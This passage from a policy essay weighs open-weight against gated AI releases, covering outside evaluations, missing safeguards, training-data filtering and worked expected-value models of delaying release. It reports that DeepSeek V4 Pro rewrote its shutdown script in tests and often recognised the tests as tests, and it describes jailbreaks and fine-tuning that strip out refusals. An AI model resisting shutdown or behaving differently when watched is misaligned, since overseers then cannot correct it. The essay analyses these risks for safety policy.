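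Agarwal's audit is the best evidence here that a small organisation can contribute. It came out two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, has a single author, and includes most of its logs, though not the model's individual answers to the knowledge tests. Agarwal still needed closed models to grade replies and provide comparisons. Some of this work involved questions about dangerous biology, and OpenAI later revoked Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use. Agarwal found no sign that this had affected the results, but an auditor of an open model still lost access to a tool because a closed provider could not, or did not, distinguish testing from misuse.

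With open weights, the university clinic in the made-up case could start its study of distressed people's conversations on the day of release, without applying to anyone. It could also run the model on its own machines, so no outside company would see sensitive conversations. But it would need to find the money and technical staff, and it would learn little about the closed models its patients might be using.

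Until the weights are published, the developer of an open-weight model controls who has access to it, just as the developer of a closed model does. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after Z.AI released the weights (CAISI, 2026). If CAISI had found a dangerous fault, Z.AI could have corrected its own service and later versions, but not the copies people had already downloaded. The results could still help a hospital decide whether to use the model, or help security teams prepare for attackers who use it.

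The joint test of Kimi K3 came only four days before Moonshot published the weights, which left very little time to correct a serious fault and test the model again. Moonshot published on schedule, but that does not show it ignored the results, since the institutes had found the model well below the strongest ones. In any case, the test's timing did not depend on the weights being open. Outsiders who want to influence a release need someone to grant them access beforehand.

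Open weights remove the developer's veto over tests after release. Z.AI could not stop CAISI from contradicting its account of GLM-5.2, and Moonshot could not confine Agarwal to its filtered service. This matters even if only a few groups can afford a thorough test, because a developer with a veto could stop those groups too. CAISI, Agarwal and the clinic may all download a model, but they do not have equal means to test it.

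## What is lost when the weights are published

CAISI and Agarwal could download open models and test them without asking permission. People who want to misuse a model can download it just as freely, and their copies lack the filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider uses when it hosts the model itself. Researchers have measured parts of this loss. The loss is most serious when the person running the copy is hostile, because people who mean no harm can restore many of the protections.

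### What happens to each safeguard

Filters are the simplest case, because they run on the provider's servers and are not in the file people download. A hospital that runs its own copy can add filters, and probably should, but someone who wants help with an attack will leave them out.

Monitoring is harder to replace. A provider may notice that one customer has spent three weeks asking for the parts of an attack, even if each request looked harmless on its own. When people run copies privately, nobody can see such a pattern, and there are no central logs to search afterwards. The developer also learns less about how people misuse its model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The warning seems right, since smaller misuse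 of an open model could go on for a long time before anyone connected it with the model.

The nearest substitute for identity checks and bans is a licence, which is difficult to enforce. It may deter a company that fears a lawsuit but is unlikely to deter a criminal. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

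If a developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, and most careful users will install it, but an attacker who finds the fault useful will keep the old version. Withdrawing the old version does not solve this problem, because copies are easy to store even when they are expensive to run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

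Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its trained refusals, or damage them by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore deploy a less safe model without knowing it.

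An ability the model never learned is also missing from every copy, unless someone trains it in. Removing dangerous material from the training data is therefore the most promising protection for open models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

In November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. DeepSeek had commissioned it to test a version of its open-weight model V4 Pro labelled 0813. The assessment measures how much the model depends on guardrails, which are safeguards outside the weights, by comparing its behaviour with and without them.

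Some of the tests gave the model a chance to interfere with its own shutdown. Without guardrails, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of what Concordia AI calls the relevant cases. Guardrails reduced this to 12%, preventing about seven in ten of these incidents.

Concordia AI also attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, which lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks.

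The results on shutdown and on biology have different implications for open release. A company that runs V4 Pro on its own machines does not want the model to rewrite a shutdown script, so it has a reason to install guardrails, but it may not know it needs them or may install poor ones. A person who wants help with a biological weapon has every reason to leave them out, and biology is where the guardrails helped most.

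Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the shutdown figures because it often found signs that the model had recognised the test as a test. The model might have behaved better because it thought someone was watching, or worse because it treated the exercise as a game. Still, the general finding has some support. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that, according to a Chinese safety group, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

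The 40% figure is not the worst case. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with black-box access, so its results show how the model behaves without outer protections but not after a hostile holder has retrained it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new release policy requires tests without guardrails before the company publishes weights. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not cover retraining either.

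DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not review, revise or veto the evaluation's findings, whereas Anthropic could require redactions from METR. But METR had much deeper access.

The missing safeguards matter only to the extent that the model can do something dangerous. Concordia AI found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. The model could help a person find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. CAISI had put an earlier version, from April, about eight months behind the most capable models. Concordia AI is right that a weaker model can still be riskier to release than a stronger one with good safeguards, but the same lack of safeguards would be considerably more worrying in a much more capable model.

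### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b, it asked whether determined attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

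In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first retrained a copy to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it did as well as before on general tests. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

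The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. On separate tests with SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

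The extra training made even less difference to hacking. The researchers tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack required chaining several steps together. Without hints, gpt-oss failed on all five, both before and after retraining, and so did o3. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

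This was a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses, because a serious attacker would remove the refusals. It also used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers could not match. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was fairly small and their agents used simple tools, so a more inventive attacker might have got more out of the model.

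OpenAI accepted greater abilities in a model it hosted than in one it published. It was already offering ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, while treating it as High in biology, evidently because it thought provider-side safeguards made that acceptable. Publishing the weights of gpt-oss meant giving up those safeguards, and OpenAI first looked for evidence that the model was below High. By contrast, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the documentation of some earlier DeepSeek models. DeepSeek may have tested them without saying so, but the public had no way of knowing.

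The reassuring result on hacking is now out of date. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Few were specific to hacking. Developers have since worked hard on these weaknesses because ordinary customers want models that can finish long tasks. By July 2026, the open model Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. OpenAI used five different networks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but those networks were simpler, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on them in 2025.

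TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the tests. The leading American models reached step 28.5 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the versions sold to the public. An ordinary customer can therefore get a stronger model with those safeguards or download a weaker one without them, and it is not obvious which is more useful to an attacker.

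OpenAI's second question has also become harder to answer. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release was a large step. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Comparing a new model with existing ones is informative only alongside a judgement of how much total danger is acceptable.

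### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Retraining can undo a model's refusal to do a task because the ability to do it is still in the weights. If the model never acquired that ability, an attacker has to teach it the task, which should take more effort. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more effort.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents that might teach a model about biological threats. To find those documents, a program searched for terms associated with the subject. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was between 8% and 10% of the total. A milder filter used a small model to check some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. Filtering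 used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

For safety, the researchers tested the models with questions about fairly harmless biology related to making weapons, rather than on the instructions themselves. People who know the dangerous material could probably answer these questions. The filtered models did much worse on them than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance on one form of the test. On general knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

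The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles also undid one of these earlier methods but had no effect on the filtered models. Removing material from training therefore protects against accidentally undoing the safeguard as well as against deliberate attack.

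Ten thousand steps is still not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost less than $100 at GMI Cloud's advertised rental price of $2.60 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think the greater obstacle is finding good training material, since the collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense would stop many amateurs, but perhaps not a state or a well-funded group.

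An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them questions together with a passage that contained the answer, which limits how much filtering can achieve for a model that can search the web or read documents. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because a person who has already found the passage could read it themselves, but a capable model might still help by explaining the passage or combining it with others. Adding a second kind of built-in safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, though none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks.

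Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that specialised facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or obedience from almost any text. If so, developers could not prevent a model from resisting shutdown just by deleting stories about computers that do so.

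It is uncertain how well these results apply to the largest models. The test models were small, could not hold a conversation, and answered multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biology data and cut several other biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This is probably because OpenAI removed less than O'Brien and colleagues did, though larger models may also be able to work out more of what is missing.

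### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that competes with the best. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the practice tasks on which it learned by trial and error, but kept the material for general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

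Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still improved by 48 points, compared with 57.5 without the removal. Moonshot thus prevented about a sixth of the increase.

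The remaining 48 points probably came largely from better programming and more persistence. A model that can read a large program, run it and work out why it crashes has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Removing everything useful for hacking would leave a model that could not program, which few people would want. Biology may be easier to filter because fewer documents teach the dangerous parts and most customers would hardly miss them.

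The modest effect may have another cause. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. If Moonshot removed the material only from the further training, anything Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking would still be there. In the Deep Ignorance study, by contrast, the researchers kept the material out of every stage of the filtered models' training.

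Outsiders can check the released model's 81% because Moonshot has published the weights, but they can check the 90.5% only if the company also lets them test the version it didn't release. Otherwise, they have to rely on Moonshot for how much the removal achieved.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also hurts defenders, because repairing software takes many of the same skills as attacking it. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own systems, but a model that is worse at finding flaws will help them less. The provider of a hosted model can avoid some of this loss, whereas an open-weight developer has to choose a single level of ability for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and let trusted users look it up in a separate database.

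Removing material from the training data can ensure that a model is worse at a particular subject when people first download it and that improving it takes some work, but it cannot stop people from doing that work. It also offers little protection when the dangerous skill is mostly a useful skill applied to a bad end.

### When the gate fails

Gated safeguards also fail, as defenders of open release often point out. Users regularly find jailbreaks, and Concordia AI's attacks succeeded often enough to show that added guardrails are far from complete protection. People can also lie about who they are, sell an account after passing an identity check, or steal the weights.

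False identities can work on a large scale. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. Anthropic noticed the accounts, but by then the companies would already have had an enormous number of replies, which banning the accounts could not get back.

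An incomplete safeguard can still limit the damage. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on replies from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training might explain why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but much weaker at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so the copied replies would have contained little on the subject. But Moonshot may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. If the filters did hold Moonshot back, the effect was brief, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was capable at hacking by October.

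The safeguards of a hosted model are better judged together than one at a time, because the protection each one gives depends on the others. Suppose that filters and refusals stop 98% of an attacker's attempts, and that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. With five separate accounts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 60%. If the provider never banned anyone, the attacker could keep trying and would almost certainly succeed eventually. The filters are equally good in all three cases, and the differences come from monitoring and identity checks. An attacker with the weights faces none of these obstacles.

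The calculation is usually too pessimistic because it counts a single success as a complete failure of the safeguards. A serious attack may require dozens of useful answers, and each gives the provider another chance to detect it. The provider can then fix the weakness for all users. The following table compares what a developer can do about several kinds of failure.

| Failure | Can the developer notice? | What it can still do | What it cannot undo |
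|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gets past a hosted model's filters | Often, from its logs | Change the filters, ban the account or withdraw the model | Help the model has already given |
| Companies copy replies through false accounts | Sometimes, after many requests | Close the accounts and tighten its checks | The copied replies, and any model trained on them |
| Someone steals the weights | Only if it discovers the theft | Prevent another theft and warn possible victims | The thief's copy |
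| Someone misuses published weights | Rarely, unless an outsider reports it | Publish a safer version | Every copy already downloaded |

Theft is the hardest case for supporters of gating, because the thief gets everything that an open release would have provided. It may even be worse than open release in one respect, because evaluators and people who defend computer systems can study the model attackers are using if it is published, but most defenders have no access to it if it is stolen. Theft is less harmful in another respect, since one group with a secret copy can do less than thousands of groups with public ones, and a thief may prefer not to share. How the two compare depends on how likely a theft is, which outsiders have little way to judge.

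The control that lets a developer repair a hosted model also has drawbacks. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled the version everyone used, but that control also let the faulty update reach everyone at once. A clinic running its own copy of an open model would have kept the version it had tested. The US government could also make Anthropic switch off Fable for every user, including those using it to repair software, which nobody could have done with GLM-5.2.

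But these are mostly failures that somebody notices and reverses. OpenAI's bad update lasted a short time, and Fable came back after 18 days. If an open model turns out to give novices real help with a biological weapon, the developer cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. A provider's advantage depends on its noticing such a fault and being willing to act, so the advantage is much smaller if the provider rarely looks at its logs or puts sales first. It is greatest when the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to intervene.

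## Releasing before the uncertainty is reduced

Nobody can recall published weights, so developers have a reason to restrict access to a new model until they know more about it, even if they plan to publish its weights eventually. The strength of this reason depends on what they learn in the meantime and on what other developers release.

### The argument for waiting

The argument has four steps:

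1. When a developer finishes a model, nobody knows everything the model can do.
2. Testing reduces that uncertainty.
3. A developer can open a gate later, but it can never recall published weights.
4. Waiting for test results is therefore valuable, even if the model is probably safe.

The first step is hard to deny for the most capable models, because abilities sometimes jump from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated computer network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, by routes AISI's staff had not intended. Anyone who judged the new model by the old one's results would have badly underestimated it. The step is weaker for a model that is only slightly better than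 those already in use, because people have had months to find out what such models do.

The second step holds only for tests that can detect what they are designed to detect. The third is true, but a company may keep access restricted long after testing ends because it makes money from hosting the model. Gating can also cause irreversible losses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes among them a security breach at the provider, political capture, and the failure of a widely used service.

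The same reasoning applies to buying a house. A buyer who waits for a survey loses a few weeks and has to pay the surveyor, and most surveys find nothing terrible. The survey is still worth having because the buyer can walk away before the purchase but not after it, an advantage economists call the option value of waiting.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model brings benefits worth 20 units, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and does harm worth 150 units. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives 0.1 × 150 = 15. Releasing the model now is therefore worth 20 − 15 = 5 units on average.

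The developer could instead wait for a test. Waiting reduces the payoff by 2, which covers the testers' work and the benefits people miss in the meantime. The test catches 70% of dangerous models but wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. A stopped model is never released, so it yields nothing. The following table shows what would happen to 100 such models.

| | Number | Stopped by the test | Released |
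|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| All | 100 | 16 | 84 |

If the developer waits for the test, it gets the benefit of 20 in 84% of cases and causes the harm of 150 in 3%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.84 × 20 − 0.03 × 150 − 2 = 10.3, about twice as much as releasing now. The test reduces the expected harm from 15 to 4.5, a gain of 10.5, but the developer loses 3.2 in benefits from models it does not release and 2 from the wait itself.

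A developer whose model fails the test should not release it, even though the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous. Of the 16 stopped models, nine are safe and seven are dangerous, so the chance that a stopped model is dangerous is about 44%. The expected value of releasing it anyway is 20 − 0.44 × 150, or about −46.

### The test behind the gate

Now suppose the evaluators have poor access. Like the security firm in the earlier made-up case, they get a few days with the filters on, and they catch only 30% of dangerous models. Of every 100 models, the developer then releases 81 safe ones and 7 dangerous ones. Waiting is worth 0.88 × 20 − 0.07 × 150 − 2 = 5.1, barely better than releasing now. If the test caught fewer than about 29% of dangerous models, waiting would be worse than releasing now.

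In both cases the developer could announce that the model had passed an outside test. After the good test, the chance that a released model is dangerous falls from 10% to 3.6%, but after the poor one it falls only to 8%.

A good test also loses much of its value if the developer releases models that fail it. If the developer releases a random half of them, waiting with the good test is worth only about 6.7. Deciding what follows from a bad result is part of evaluation power, and in this example it matters nearly as much as how deeply evaluators can examine the model.

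The value of gating a model therefore depends on how well it is tested while access is restricted. This connects two complaints that people usually make separately: that developers control who tests their models, and that publishing weights is irreversible. A developer that gates a model for safety but gives outsiders only a week of shallow access gives up all the benefits of open release in the meantime and learns little about the model's risks. The better access that critics want for evaluators would make gating worthwhile. The same applies to a developer that plans to publish the weights, since it can wait for a thorough test first.

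A real developer would have options that the example leaves out. It could repair a stopped model and test it again, or offer it as a hosted service with filters, so the stopped models would not be a complete loss. It could also let some people use the model during the test. These options make waiting more attractive than it is in the example. The example also treats every model as either safe or dangerous, although most models are useful for only some harmful tasks.

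Averages also hide who gains and who loses. Commey's model allows for a developer that bears only a share of the harm. If the developer in the example keeps all the benefits and bears a tenth of the harm, releasing now is worth 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 to it, and waiting is worth 16.8 − 0.45 − 2 = 14.35. It would release at once, although waiting is better for everyone taken together. Some people would also refuse to accept a small chance of mass deaths in exchange for ordinary benefits, whatever the average.

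The least realistic assumption is that somebody knows the probability of danger. If it were 3% instead of 10%, releasing now would be worth 15.5 and waiting 14.3, so releasing now would become the better choice. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance for a new kind of model.

### Marginal risk

The example so far has counted all the harm people could do with the model, including harm they could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the facts are alarming.

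Suppose rival models already allow most of the harm, so this release adds only 50. Releasing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 15. Waiting for the good test is worth 0.84 × 20 − 0.03 × 50 − 2 = 13.3, so the developer should release the model now. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would not make waiting worthwhile if it still stopped 10% of the safe ones, because there is too little harm left to prevent.

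Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the existing risk and defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They stress that the gaps made these studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not make them wrong.

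The method does not always support release. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, since attackers had long had automated tools for this. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the model with others who had no technical skill.

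The judgement about software is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's programmers publish their repairs before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a repair to work out the flaw it fixes. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open model can produce such attacks, but to judge how much it adds, one would need to know what they would cost a skilled person or someone using a closed model.

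What an open release is compared with can determine whether it appears to add risk. An open model can still help an attacker when closed models have the same ability, because using a closed model means getting past its filters and avoiding a ban. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to examine how well such safeguards work rather than assume that they do. The release should therefore be compared with the help an attacker can actually get from a closed model, which lies somewhere between what the model can do and what it does for an ordinary customer.

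The worked example also favours release because it cuts the harm by two-thirds to account for rival models but leaves the benefit at 20. If the rivals also provide two-thirds of the benefit, this release adds only about 6.7. Releasing now is then worth 1.7 and waiting is worth 2.1, so waiting is again the better choice. Whether the benefit shrinks along with the harm depends on the kind of rival. Another open-weight model probably duplicates both. A closed model with leaky filters may already help attackers, but a hospital cannot run it on its own machines. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and so is not a complete guide to release decisions.

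It also covers only known kinds of risk, which is a serious limitation because the argument for waiting starts from the possibility that a model has abilities nobody has thought of. Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss that many small additions can make a large total.

### How long rivals take to catch up

Marginal risk changes over time, since an ability that only one company has today may be available to anyone next year. The open-weight lag is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones on a given ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyberattacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

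The lower figure comes from AISI's short tasks, which range in difficulty from technically trained beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it had fewer networks than tasks. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also stall in a long attack because it plans badly. The networks had no active defenders, so neither figure shows how long it would take open models to match closed ones against a well-protected company.

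Other estimates of the lag depend on what the researchers measured. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on a combined index of hacking ability. The lag seems shorter for general ability. Epoch AI put it at about three months on average in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with a given score to the release of the weights of an open model that matched it, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

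A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, which can be large if closed models have just improved quickly. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and in July the institute did not know whether open models would repeat them. At that time, AISI and CAISI still found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

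Its successor went much further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while open models had become better at hacking. By November, anyone could download a model about as good at these attacks as Mythos 5, which only approved American organisations could use in July.

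This suggests that a closed developer can keep a hacking ability from the public for roughly half a year by gating access to it. AISI describes this as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. An open-weight developer would end that preparation time at once by publishing a model that matches the best closed ones, but would hardly change it by publishing one no better than existing open models.

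### Whom waiting delays

Delaying a model's release to allow time for preparation is useful only if the delay holds up attackers. Commey distinguishes defenders from two kinds of attacker. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a restricted model, copy its abilities through its replies, or use a comparable foreign one. Defenders with little money often lack these options, so withholding a model may delay them longer than it delays sophisticated attackers.

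Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a constant average rate, λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that an open release would add for that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be without a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more for the defenders.

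This does not show that release is better, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitute for the model and would gain nearly all of its usefulness. Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. With a rate of 0.2 for these attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much for the attackers.

A developer can also give selected defenders a head start and publish afterwards. For this to work, the defenders must put their protection in place before the weights come out and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

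μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative μ of 2.5 means that defenders need about five months on average. A head start of two weeks, the length of Z.AI's delay with GLM-5.3, then has about a 9% chance of success. Six months gives 60% and a year gives 70%, but no head start could do better than 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. These figures describe one typical defender, so a short head start could still help those who work fastest.

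Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31.3%, continued gating in 18.3%, and publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, the share for continued gating rose to 32.3%. Gating did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. Nobody has measured either condition well enough to know whether it holds.

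Restrictions have held up a defender in at least one case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They first tried hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with their own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the records inside the company. Commey points out that this does not show that open weights would have prevented the break-in. The staff also had access to the commercial models and were blocked only by the filters, so providers could fix the problem by giving known emergency teams a version that accepts such material.

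Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, draws the broader lesson that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's Papadatos finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders. A technology company with its own security staff can use a new model almost immediately, while a hospital may have to wait for a supplier to fix its software and then find a safe time to install the update.

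### The case against holding open models back

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, objects to publishing weights only for models that trail the best closed ones. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss two days before it launched its stronger closed model, GPT-5. Meta, which had long supported open release, was suggesting that it might keep its most capable future models closed. The essay warns that if the most capable models become essential and stay closed, everyone else will have to rent them from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt them, a situation it calls "digital feudalism".

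The essay proposes allowing powerful open models by default. A government could restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce, and only if the evidence met a minimum level of confidence. The essay also argues that others besides developers can protect against misuse. Banks can block payments to criminals, security companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Licensing and liability rules would also be harder on open-weight developers, who cannot control what happens to copies of their models.

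One reply to the demand for confident evidence is that uncertainty is a reason to wait for better tests. Evidence about a new model is bound to be limited before release, and the best evidence of harm would arrive too late to recall the weights. In the worked example, the developer thinks the model is probably safe, but waiting for the good test is still worth twice as much as releasing now because the developer isn't certain.

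But AI Frontiers has a point about the source of estimates like the 10%. A company that profits from hosting its model has a reason to choose a high figure, and Commey observes that gating protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company may also have a reason to choose a low figure, since publishing weights can undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse. An outside evaluator with no financial stake in the release decision is better placed than the developer to make the estimate.

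In August 2025, the essay said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For cyberattacks, that claim is hard to maintain after the results from AISI's simulated networks and the Firefox experiment. It may still describe other risks fairly, and the essay's argument about banks and suppliers does not depend on it.

The fear of digital feudalism also looks less pressing now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that is mainly because Chinese developers release strong open models. Raschka calculates that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. An American rule that kept open models behind the frontier would therefore mostly affect whose models people download, and would do little to keep strong open models from attackers, at least while Chinese companies continue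 to publish theirs.

The two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. AI Frontiers concedes that released weights may be impossible to withdraw. If necessary, it would require developers of the most capable models to have outsiders evaluate them before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document their reasons for releasing. This amounts to a short delay for testing. The remaining disagreement is over inconclusive results. AI Frontiers would generally let the developer publish, while supporters of waiting would keep access restricted until someone had run a better test.

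## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 compared

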